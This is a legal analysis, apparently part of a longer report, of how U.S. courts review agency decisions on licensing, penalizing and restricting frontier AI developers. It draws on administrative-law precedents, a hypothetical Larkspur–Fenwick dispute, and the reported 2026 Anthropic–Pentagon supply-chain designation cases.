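Justice Rehnquist, joined by three others, dissented in part. He thought a change of administration was a perfectly reasonable basis for officials to reappraise the costs and benefits of a policy. The majority did not forbid this, so officials who take office after an election may treat AI models more strictly than their predecessors did, provided they give reasons that the evidence supports.

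Larkspur would probably lose if this were its only argument. The agency could plausibly say that a company's tests of its own product deserve less trust than an outsider's, and a judge is not allowed to substitute her own view for the agency's. Larkspur's chances would be better if its application had explained why its internal tests were just as demanding and the agency had ignored the explanation.

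Larkspur has to put that explanation in its application because judges normally consider only the evidence the agency had. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), two makers of flavored e-cigarette liquids cited a study suggesting that high school students were losing interest in devices like theirs. The Court would not consider the study because it was not in the agency's record and had come out after the companies applied.

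### Changes of position

Larkspur next argues that the agency has changed its position. Courts review this argument under the change-in-position doctrine, which developed largely from a dispute over expletives on television.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) at one time did not punish broadcasters for a fleeting, nonliteral use of an offensive word. It then announced, while deciding a case, that even a single such use could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new policy under the APA. An agency that changes its policy must ordinarily show that it knows it is doing so, and must have good reasons for a policy that its statute permits. It need not convince a judge that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets serious reliance on the old one.

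The Labor Department failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro*. Since 1978 it had treated service advisors, who sell repairs to customers at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had negotiated their pay plans on that basis. In 2011 the department reversed its position with almost no explanation, and the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) held that this was not enough after so many years of reliance. The dealers won permanently in 2018 on a different ground, when the Court held by 5 votes to 4 that the statute itself exempts service advisors (SCOTUSblog, *Encino Motorcars, LLC v. Navarro*).

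Reliance on a policy can also affect how an agency may end it. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court set aside the department's abrupt ending of a program that had allowed hundreds of thousands of people to stay and work in the country after arriving as children. Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* explains that, even if the program was unlawful, the department should have considered a phase-out. By the same reasoning, an agency that tightened its criteria for AI models might have to consider whether to exempt models already in training.

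The 2026 decision that prompted the Notice & Comment post limits the doctrine. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that an agency need not explain a new reading of a statute if the court finds that the statute unambiguously supports it. If the licensing law plainly covered a developer's internal use of a model, Larkspur would gain little by showing that the agency had once said otherwise. Reed Shaw of Governing for Impact, who wrote the post, argues that the ruling does not apply to policy choices. A phrase as open as "consistent with public safety" would probably leave the agency such a choice, so it would still have to explain a change in what evidence it accepts.

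*Tossing Sand In The Regulatory Gears* (2024) argues that between 2019 and 2024 the Supreme Court made it considerably harder for agencies to change policy, partly by strengthening this kind of review. The Court's 2025 e-cigarette decision suggests that this review may help license applicants less, because the Court was reluctant to find that the agency had changed anything.

### Criteria that become clear only after the application

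The e-cigarette case is probably the closest precedent for a developer that learns the licensing criteria when its own application is refused. In 2016 the FDA brought e-cigarettes under a law that forbids the sale of a new tobacco product unless the agency finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". A court set 9 September 2020 as the deadline for applications, and more than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products.

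The FDA gave applicants a lot of advice but no clear test. In 2018, FDA officials told applicants that the agency required no "specific studies". In its 2019 guidance, the agency allowed reviews of published research but called them a less robust form of support. The two companies in the case submitted such a review, and one added a customer survey.

An internal memorandum of July 2021 was much stricter, stating that an application would have a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized trial nor a study following the same users over time. A second memorandum in August was more flexible, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency then refused both companies' applications because they had not reliably shown that their fruit, candy and dessert flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored products did. It adopted its final rule on the contents of applications in October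 2021, after the refusals.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, decided that the FDA had changed its requirements without warning. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on three of the four points in dispute. The FDA had never promised to accept weaker evidence, so it had not broken a commitment. It had not told applicants to compare their flavors with tobacco, but the Court called this requirement a "predictable outgrowth" of earlier advice about comparing products and about flavors that attract children. The companies had tried to make such comparisons in their applications, which suggested that they had understood.

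The companies also had no serious reliance interest. A guess about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion does not count as one, even if the companies believed that the FDA would be more lenient toward their type of device. The Court contrasted their position with the decades of reliance in *Encino*. The "fatal flaw" memorandum did not help the companies either, because the FDA said it had not used the memorandum, and judges presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith.

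On the fourth point, the FDA had told applicants that their plans for keeping products away from minors would be "critical", but then did not read them "for the sake of efficiency". The agency did not defend this conduct and argued only that reading the plans would have made no difference.

On this precedent, Larkspur has a weak case. The guidance let it choose how to show that its safeguards worked, but did not say that internal tests would be enough. The agency could call outside testing a predictable outgrowth of its request for convincing evidence. Larkspur would have a much stronger case if the guidance had said "outside testing is not required", particularly if Larkspur had canceled a contract with an outside tester after reading it. Even then, it would be an open question whether the doctrine applies to nonbinding guidance, since the Court only assumed that it does.

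Justice Alito's opinion described the FDA as "unable or unwilling" to say precisely what applicants had to provide. Justice Sotomayor joined the opinion but rejected that description. She thought the agency had reasonably left applicants some flexibility, and that they should have expected to need rigorous evidence for products so risky for young people. A court could take the same view of developers that ask to release a powerful hacking tool.

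### A general rule hidden in individual refusals

The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA should have set its standard through rulemaking. In August 2026, the Fifth Circuit held in *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* that it should have. The FDA had used the same comparison with tobacco flavors to refuse menthol and other flavored products, and the court found that requiring this comparison amounted to a general rule. The APA requires an agency to publish a proposal for such a rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

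The judges pointed to more than a million refusals on the same ground and to internal memoranda that appeared to bind the FDA's reviewers. They also concluded that none of the three reasons given in *Chenery* for deciding case by case applied, because the FDA had foreseen the danger to young people, had considered millions of applications, and was applying one uniform requirement to all of them.

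The court also doubted that an agency could ever create a general standard through informal adjudication, which requires no hearing and is how agencies decide most federal licenses. It noted that applicants had learned of the requirement only when the FDA refused their applications, and had no chance to fix them.

If other courts follow *NicQuid*, an agency could not impose outside testing on every AI developer just by including that requirement in its decision to refuse Larkspur a license. It could still require outside testing of Larkspur's model for reasons specific to that model. In a labor case earlier in 2026, the Sixth Circuit similarly held that a standard an agency announces in adjudication must come from the facts of the case and help resolve it.

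Developers have reason to be cautious about relying on *NicQuid*. It binds only federal courts in three states, and the Supreme Court has long said that agencies may generally develop standards through either rulemaking or case-by-case decisions. The uniformity of a million refusals was also strong evidence, whereas an agency that licenses frontier models might make a dozen decisions a year.

Larkspur would also have trouble showing that the agency was applying a hidden rule. It would need evidence that officials required outside testing from everyone, but Fenwick got a license without it, and this inconsistency, which Larkspur objects to, is good evidence that no general rule existed.

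### Like cases alike

Larkspur's strongest argument rests on the same inconsistency, because an agency that treats similar parties differently has to explain why. The classic case involved Melody Music, a company with a radio station in Florida. Its owners, Jack Barry and Dan Enright, had produced television quiz shows in the 1950s whose contestants received the answers in advance. The FCC refused to renew the station's license because of the scandal, though it renewed the licenses of NBC, which had broadcast the rigged shows.

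In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the FCC had not given a good reason for treating a producer more harshly than a network, though it might have had one. The court added that listing factual differences would not be enough, and that the FCC would have to explain why those differences mattered for the purposes of the Communications Act.

The D.C. Circuit applied the same principle to a financial product in *Grayscale Investments v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had allowed exchanges to list two funds that held bitcoin futures, contracts to trade bitcoin at a later date. It rejected a proposal to list Grayscale's fund, which held bitcoin itself, because it was not satisfied that the exchange could detect fraud and manipulation. All three proposals relied on the same arrangement for monitoring the futures market, and Grayscale had evidence that bitcoin and futures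 prices were 99.9 percent correlated. The court found the SEC's explanation inadequate and set aside the rejection. The SEC approved Grayscale's fund and several similar ones in January 2024.

Larkspur would have to show that its application resembled Fenwick's in every respect that mattered under the statute. The equal scores and safeguards help show this. The agency might reply that Fenwick sells only to banks, while Larkspur would sell to anyone with a credit card. That could be a good answer if the agency gave this reason in its refusal and explained how the difference affects public safety. The agency could not rely on it if its lawyers thought of it only after Larkspur sued, because a court judges a decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time.

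Larkspur could have difficulty getting the evidence. It knows its own score, but Fenwick's application may contain trade secrets and security details. Grayscale could compare its proposal with orders the SEC had published, but if the AI agency publishes only the names of successful applicants, Larkspur might never learn that the two applications were alike.

The agency can also admit that licensing Fenwick was a mistake. Equal treatment does not oblige it to repeat an error, so it could require outside testing from now on and review Fenwick's license. Fenwick would then lose its license, and Larkspur would still not have one despite winning its argument about consistency.

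### Unequal penalties

Courts tolerate much more inconsistency when an agency chooses a penalty. Suppose the agency later licenses Larkspur too, and both developers report a serious jailbreak four days late. The agency gives Fenwick a warning but suspends Larkspur's license for 20 days.

The Supreme Court upheld a 20-day suspension in *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973). The Agriculture Department had suspended the registration of Glover, which ran a livestock market in Arkansas, for entering false cattle weights despite earlier warnings. An appeals court removed the suspension, partly because the department had usually reserved suspensions for intentional and flagrant violations. The Supreme Court restored it, holding that a penalty within an agency's authority does not become invalid because the agency has been more lenient in other cases. A judge may overturn the agency's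 choice of penalty only if it is "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact".

To have the suspension set aside, Larkspur would have to prove that the statute does not permit it or that the facts do not support it, and Fenwick's warning would not prove either.

*Butz* does not excuse an agency from giving reasons. In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the D.C. Circuit reviewed the health department's decision to exclude three former drug company executives from federal health programs for 12 years. The executives had pleaded guilty to misdemeanors over the marketing of the painkiller OxyContin. The court accepted that the department had the power to exclude them, but set the decision aside because the department had not adequately explained why the period was so much longer than in its earlier cases. Larkspur could use this ruling to demand an explanation, but a short one might be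 enough, such as that Larkspur had been late before or that its jailbreak was more dangerous.

### Fair notice

An agency needs to give clearer warning before it punishes a company than before it rejects an application. General Electric (GE) disposed of electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. It rinsed the transformers with a solvent, then distilled the used solvent to reuse part of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that its rules did not allow the distillation and fined GE $25,000.

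In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its own rules but threw out the agency's fine against GE. The court held that an agency can impose a fine only if a company acting in good faith could have identified "with ascertainable certainty" what the agency expected. GE could not have done so from the text of the rules, and even EPA officials had disagreed about their meaning.

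The swearing dispute later returned to the Supreme Court on this issue. In 2012 the Court set aside the FCC's findings against Fox for two brief expletives and against ABC for about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. ABC and its affiliated stations had faced fines of roughly $1.24 million. All the broadcasts aired before the FCC announced its stricter policy, so the policy could not justify punishing them, even though the Court had upheld the change in 2009 as adequately explained.

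The FCC had imposed no fine on Fox and promised not to hold the broadcasts against it, but the Court found this insufficient because the FCC had the legal power to consider a broadcaster's past offenses when setting later penalties. A developer in a similar position could argue that an official's promise of leniency does not cure a vague standard.

Suppose Larkspur's license requires "adequate testing" before each update, and the agency fines it $5 million for releasing one without outside testing. Larkspur would have to show that a careful developer could not have known that "adequate" meant outside testing. Fenwick's license would help, because it suggests that the agency had accepted internal tests. If the agency had written to Larkspur a month before the update that it expected outside testing, the defense would probably fail.

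Larkspur's fair-notice argument is weaker against the original refusal. In the e-cigarette case, the Supreme Court did not decide whether applicants have a separate constitutional right to clear criteria, and it doubted that "fair notice" added much to the change-in-position doctrine. The Fifth Circuit was more sympathetic in *NicQuid*, but it tied the duty to give fair warning to the commercial interests of companies already in the market. A developer that wants to launch its first model would find it harder to show that it had such interests at stake.

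### Suspension and revocation

Fenwick's license gives it procedural rights that Larkspur lacks. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend, revoke or annul a license, section 558(c) of the APA requires it to give the license holder written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action, and a chance "to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements".

If the agency decided to end the inconsistency by revoking Fenwick's license, it would first have to tell Fenwick that the lack of outside testing was a problem. Fenwick could then hire a testing company, pass the test and keep its license. Larkspur had no similar right to fix its application.

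The section has two broad exceptions. The agency need not give notice or a second chance if the licensee acted willfully, which many courts take to include careless disregard of a legal duty as well as deliberate violations. It can also act at once when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise".

An agency that feared a model could be used for hacking would naturally invoke public safety. Fenwick could answer that officials knew how the company had tested its safeguards when they granted the license, and that nothing had happened since. A judge might well accept that, since an agency that had left the model on the market for six months would have trouble explaining why it could not wait another two weeks. The answer would be much weaker if someone had published a working jailbreak the day before the agency acted.

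Two other parts of section 558(c) limit an agency's ability to pressure a developer by delaying. An agency must decide a license application within a reasonable time, and another section of the APA lets a court order the agency to act, but not to grant the license. If a company applies on time to renew a license for a continuing activity, the old license stays in force until the agency decides. Fenwick could therefore keep its model on the market during a slow renewal, while Larkspur would have to wait.

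Section 558(c) protects only companies that already have a license. If a developer has been selling a model without a license because the law did not require one, and officials then impose a license requirement for the first time, the section gives the developer no right to notice and correction.

### Why winning usually leads to a new decision

If a judge finds that the agency treated Larkspur unfairly, the court normally returns the case to the agency for another decision instead of granting the license. Lawyers call this the remand rule. Congress gave the power to judge public safety to the agency, and a court that granted the license would be using that power itself.

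What the developer can do in the meantime depends on what the judge has set aside:

| Decision set aside | Developer's position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Refusal of a new license | The application is pending again, and the developer still may not release the model |
| Suspension or revocation | The license is back in force |
| Fine | The developer does not have to pay |
| Order halting a model that needed no license | The developer may release the model unless the agency issues a new order |

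A court victory helps a developer more under a law that lets officials halt models than under one that requires a license for every release. A successful challenge under the FRONTIER Act, for example, would normally put the model back on the market.

The agency can reach the same result again if it finds a lawful reason, as the SEC did in *Chenery*. In Larkspur's case, it might explain that Fenwick sells only to banks. The agency can also change its mind, as the SEC did after *Grayscale*. The insurers that won *State Farm* also eventually got a new standard. According to a Justice Department brief, the standard required automatic protection in all new cars after a four-year phase-in that began in September 1986, more than three years after the Court's decision.

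A court can order the agency to grant a license if the law allows only one outcome. A statute with "shall" and published tests might allow only one. Larkspur's statute uses "may", so such an order is unlikely.

A judge can also decline to send a case back to the agency if the agency's mistake clearly made no difference. Courts have not settled how clear this must be. The FDA argued that its failure to read the e-cigarette companies' plans was harmless because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and refused them too. The Fifth Circuit had held that an error is harmless only if the law would have required the same result anyway. The U.S. Supreme Court found that test too strict, but suspected that the FDA's approach was too loose, and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that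 the Supreme Court gave little additional guidance.

If an AI agency forgot to read Larkspur's plan for handling jailbreaks, it could make the FDA's argument and point to three other developers it had refused despite similar plans. A court should probably send the case back to the agency unless the plans are practically identical, because the agency had a duty to consider Larkspur's own plan.

Time may matter more than any of these rules. NicQuid applied in 2020, was refused in May 2024, won in August 2026 and still awaits a further decision. Even if the courts moved much faster for Larkspur, with a judgment after 12 months and a new decision three months later, its model would be at least 15 months old by then, which is about as long as many models stay current. A court can stay, or suspend, an agency's decision during a lawsuit, as the Fifth Circuit did for NicQuid, but suspending a refusal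 does not by itself create a license. A stay would help Fenwick more, because its model was already on sale.

### How much predictability the courts protect

Courts do less to ensure that applicants know the standard in advance than to protect the other two senses of predictability. Fair notice stops an agency from punishing a developer under a standard it could not have known, but not from refusing it a license under that standard. The e-cigarette decision gives agencies a reason to be vague, since the FDA won largely because it had made no firm commitments. *NicQuid* discourages secret general standards, though an agency could respond by deciding each application on its own facts and writing nothing down. A legislature that wants developers to know the criteria has to require the agency to publish them.

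Courts protect equal treatment better in decisions about who gets a license than in decisions about how severe a penalty should be. In both, a developer can demand that the agency explain why it treated similar cases differently, and courts will usually accept a sensible explanation. Having to explain differences in writing may make an agency decide more consistently, but only if it expects the losing developer to find out about the winner's case.

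A developer's protection against a change in agency position depends on whether it holds a license. A license holder can usually insist on notice and a chance to comply, unless officials can show an urgent danger. A developer that has relied only on guidance has to prove that the agency changed its position and explained the change poorly. Frontier developers also haven't been in business long enough to show decades of reliance, as in *Encino*, so a written term in a license would protect them far better than an official's past practice.

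## When decisions about AI developers escape effective court review

The rules on reasons, notice and equal treatment help a developer only if a judge can apply them before the model is obsolete. In 2026 Anthropic took a single dispute with the Pentagon to two courts and got a decision from each, winning in one and losing in the other. Several other ways of restricting a developer, including the one officials used against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, are much harder to challenge in court.

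### One dispute under two statutes

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had been using Claude, Anthropic's model, under a usage policy that restricted some uses. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

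On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to lift its restrictions on the use of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

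Hegseth then made two formal designations. One was under section 3252 of title 10, which a company can challenge in district court under the APA. The other was under section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and challenges to it go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. The D.C. Circuit applies much the same tests as a district court, including arbitrary-and-capricious review, so the standard of review does not explain why the results differed.

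The designations were procurement measures, not licenses. They limited what the Pentagon and its contractors could use in military work, but Anthropic did not need an official's permission to sell Claude to anyone else.

### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. On 27 August Judge Lin held that the definition covers hidden attacks but not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms.

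The Pentagon gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's staff gave evidence that the company cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than other companies' models, so its only remaining reason was that it did not trust a company that had criticized it.

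Judge Lin also held the designation arbitrary and capricious because the reasons given for it looked like a pretext. Michael prepared his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. His description of the danger changed between two court declarations a week apart. The day after the designation became final, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with believing the company was an unacceptable threat.

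The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. Hegseth had to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his notices did not discuss any. The department's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead. The government called these errors harmless, but Judge Lin disagreed because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

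On due process, the judge found that officials had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work, a combination the Constitution protects companies against. Unless there was a genuine emergency, officials had to show Anthropic their unclassified evidence before the designation and let it reply. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about remote access, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit.

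Treasury, State, Energy and five other civilian agencies had also followed the president's instruction and ordered their staff to stop using Claude. Judge Lin held those orders unlawful under section 558(b) of the APA, which forbids an agency to impose a sanction or issue an order that the law does not authorize, because they violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She set the designation aside and barred the agencies from carrying it out, though they could still lawfully end their contracts with the company.

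Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, objected to the ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call Anthropic a saboteur, particularly as the company had offered to help with the switch.

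### The ruling against Anthropic in Washington

Section 4713 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit held 2–1 that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the statute does not require a bad motive.

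Judge Lin looked mainly at Anthropic's usage policy, which the company could not enforce technically once the Pentagon had the model, while the D.C. Circuit looked at the restrictions that Anthropic had built in by training. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate any developer. The National Law Review adds that the Pentagon could designate an ordinary software company, because such a company can cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

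The majority accepted that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every military system that used Claude. It found no retaliation because the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused the contract term. It also held that the government could wait until after the designation to hear Anthropic's case, because it had a legitimate need to act quickly.

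Anthropic had little to respond to at first because it did not receive the formal determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). On 4 June, Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon had decided its request for reconsideration. The designation stayed in place. Because the hearing came after the designation, Anthropic spent about three months under the restriction before the agency answered.

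The majority took the opposite view from Judge Lin on the skipped procedures. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes the majority as finding that an earlier chance to reply "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. This reasoning is troubling for developers because an official can more easily defend skipping a hearing if he has already publicly committed himself to a result.

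Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and cover only subversive or deceptive conduct. On a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforced lawful terms in good faith. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute and "adversary" in the other. Both readings are plausible, but Henderson's limits the Secretary in a way that a supplier can understand in advance.

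### Where the two rulings leave Anthropic

The rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. Section 3252 requires a bad motive, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Judge Lin had reasonably found none. In the court's view, section 4713 does not require one. The rulings conflict on the Constitution, because the judges disagreed about whether the government had retaliated and whether it had to hear from Anthropic before acting.

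The defeat matters more in practice because the section 4713 designation remains in force, as the National Law Review explains. Military contractors still have to comply with it despite the California ruling. An agency with two overlapping powers can therefore keep a restriction even after a court rules against its use of one of them.

Neither dispute was over by late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against an earlier,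 temporary injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

Congress may settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a forum post by a spectator at the California hearing, reports that a pending defense bill would stop the Pentagon from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

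### What carries over to licensing

A customer can refuse to deal with a supplier for reasons that would not justify stopping the supplier from selling to others. The "clean break" argument was sensible for the Pentagon as a buyer, but it would be a poor one for an agency that refused a license because examining the model would take too long.

The contrast between "adversary" and "any person" applies better to licensing. Both courts said they owed officials deference on national security, yet Anthropic won under the statute that described a hostile act and lost under the one with an open-ended verb. A licensing law that listed the dangers precisely would probably restrain officials more than one that only told judges to review decisions strictly.

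The ruling on urgency could also affect halts under the FRONTIER Act, since the D.C. Circuit would hear appeals about them. That court had ruled on 18 August that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice before labeling it a Chinese military company. If the Anthropic ruling stands, an official who declares a matter urgent will have a better chance of acting before hearing from the developer.

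### Export controls and the APA

Congress allowed ordinary court review under both procurement statutes but removed most court review for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821) exempts the department's functions under the Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licenses and judicial review. A developer therefore cannot ask a judge to set aside an is-informed letter as arbitrary and capricious. It also cannot use the change-in-position doctrine, even if the letter contradicts years of published advice on cloud services.

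Despite the exemption, courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its legal powers, though *ultra vires* claims are very hard to win. FedEx brought both kinds of claim against the Commerce Department because the department held carriers liable for helping customers break export rules even if the carriers did not know what was in the packages. The D.C. Circuit rejected both in *FedEx v. Department of Commerce* (2022). An agency acts *ultra vires* only if it plainly exceeds its powers and violates a clear and mandatory command in the statute, so the claim fails if the agency's reading of the statute is merely debatable.

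Under that test, Anthropic would probably have lost if it had argued that serving a model over the internet is not an export. Its better *ultra vires* argument would have been that the department skipped the interagency process for identifying emerging technologies, but this would have worked only if a court agreed that the Act required that process. Even then, the government could have kept the restriction on the letter's other ground, military intelligence.

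A retaliation claim would have depended on evidence. Judge Lin had hostile public posts by the president and the defense secretary, an ultimatum and a contradictory email. A court would have much less evidence if an official gave only one sentence about foreign intelligence and posted nothing.

Congress could close this gap by restoring APA review for any license requirement the department imposes on a single named company. The exemption could still cover general control lists and routine license applications, where constant lawsuits might disrupt foreign policy. The law on section 4713 already lets the D.C. Circuit read classified evidence in private, so secrecy is not a convincing objection to this narrower change.

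### When officials decide not to act

A developer may also want a court to review an agency's failure to act against a competitor. Suppose a federal law requires a license for every frontier release. Larkspur delays an update for six weeks to get one. Its rival Fenwick releases a similar update without a license, and the agency refuses Larkspur's request to enforce the law.

Larkspur would probably lose in court because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the FDA to act against states that used drugs for lethal injections, a use the agency had not approved, and the FDA declined. The U.S. Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because an agency has to choose how to spend its limited staff time and does not coerce anyone by not acting.

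That reasoning fits the prisoners' case better than Larkspur's. When two companies compete directly, leniency toward one harms the other. At $20 million a week, the figure used in an earlier example, the six-week delay cost Larkspur $120 million that Fenwick did not lose.

The presumption does not hold if the statute specifies when the agency must enforce it. The Court also left open whether judges could review a general policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning the agency's duties. The administration's decision not to enforce the January 2025 rule on AI exports was a general policy, whether or not it was that extreme, but the export exemption would be an obstacle to an APA challenge.

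A legislature could require the agency to act against every unlicensed release, but officials would then have to spend time on trivial breaches. A milder duty, to answer a competitor's written complaint within 30 days and publish the reasons, would do more good than harm. Larkspur could then at least find out whether Fenwick had an exemption that Larkspur could also request.

### Requests that never become decisions

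Under the APA, a court can usually review only final agency action. An action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A request to delay a model's release may do neither. If OpenAI had sued over the request to limit GPT-5.6, the government would presumably have argued that there was no decision to review.

Judge Lin's ruling showed that officials do not escape court review just by acting informally. Hegseth gave his order to contractors in a social media post, and the government later argued that he could not have meant it literally because he had no power to issue it. She treated the post as final because the head of the department had told companies to comply immediately. The Pentagon could also have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an action unreviewable, courts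 could never stop the agencies that most clearly exceeded their powers.

A polite request is different because the company can lawfully refuse it. Even in the Anthropic case, Judge Lin rejected the section 558 claims against five agencies, including Commerce and NASA. The agencies had taken steps to comply with the president's instruction, but the evidence did not show that they had reached a final decision. An agency that acts through phone calls and drafts could therefore be less exposed to court review than one that issues a clear order.

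The Constitution offers a partial remedy. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies in order to suppress speech, even if they issue no formal order. OpenAI could have pointed to the restrictions on Fable 5 as evidence of an implied threat. But it would also have had difficulty showing that officials wanted to suppress speech rather than a hacking tool, which it would have needed to prove.

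A statute could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing and to state whether the company may refuse without consequences. If officials said the company could refuse, a later restriction based on the refusal would be easy to challenge. If they said it could not, or did not answer within ten days, the law could treat the request as a final order. Companies that want good relations with the government might still comply without complaint, so publishing the requests, with sensitive details removed, would help those companies' customers and competitors.

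### Restrictions that end before a ruling

Federal courts decide only live disputes. If officials lift a restriction during a lawsuit, a ruling may no longer make a practical difference. The case is then moot, and the judge must dismiss it. Legion LegalTech sued over the June controls on Anthropic's models but dropped its suit after the Commerce Department lifted them, so the case produced no ruling on whether the department could treat access to a model as an export.

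Mootness can prevent a ruling or undo one already made. U.S. Ordnance, a machine gun maker, sued the State Department over its refusal to grant export licenses. A district court decided the case in 2006, but the D.C. Circuit vacated the judgment in 2007 because the case had become moot, so later exporters could not rely on it as precedent.

Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. A government that stops a challenged practice during a lawsuit normally has to show that it will not start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken a man off the no-fly list and declared that they would not put him back on it based on "currently available information". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that this did not end his case. Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave, if anything, less assurance, because he reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

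Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties but always end too soon to litigate. The Supreme Court has treated even two years as too short, so 18 days would qualify. It would be harder to show that the department was likely to restrict the same company again.

These exceptions matter only if someone wants to keep suing. Anthropic had its models back and had promised to work with the government on future releases, so it had little reason to spend another year in court, and most customers would have even less.

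The APA does not allow a company to claim money damages from the government, but a licensing statute could let a developer recover part of the revenue it lost through an unlawful halt. The dispute over money would keep the case from becoming moot when the halt ended. A low cap on compensation would be wise, since officials who feared the government would owe billions might hesitate to stop a dangerous model.

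### How long a ruling takes

Anthropic waited 171 days for judgment in California and 200 days in Washington, even though the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite its case. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had sued over the Fable 5 letter on the day it arrived and the courts had moved at the same speed.

| Step in the supply-chain cases | Days after Anthropic sued | Equivalent date for a suit filed on 12 June |
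|---|---|---|
| California court grants a temporary injunction | 17 | 29 June |
| Seven-day pause on the injunction ends | 24 | 6 July |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | 30 | 12 July |
| D.C. Circuit hears argument | 71 | 22 August |
| Judgment in California | 171 | 30 November |
| Judgment in the D.C. Circuit | 200 | 29 December |

The department lifted the Fable 5 restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. The injunction was the fastest result in either court, but one that took as long would not have taken effect until the restriction was over. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, but Anthropic asked for one in March and got the injunction 17 days later. Anthropic would also have needed a claim that survives the export exemption.

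Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, estimates that the median model stays in the lead for about seven weeks. The 18-day restriction lasted more than a third of that time. The California judgment took about three and a half times as long as the seven weeks, and the D.C. Circuit's took about four times as long. A model can still make money after it loses the lead, but a judgment issued by then can't restore the weeks when the developer had the least competition.

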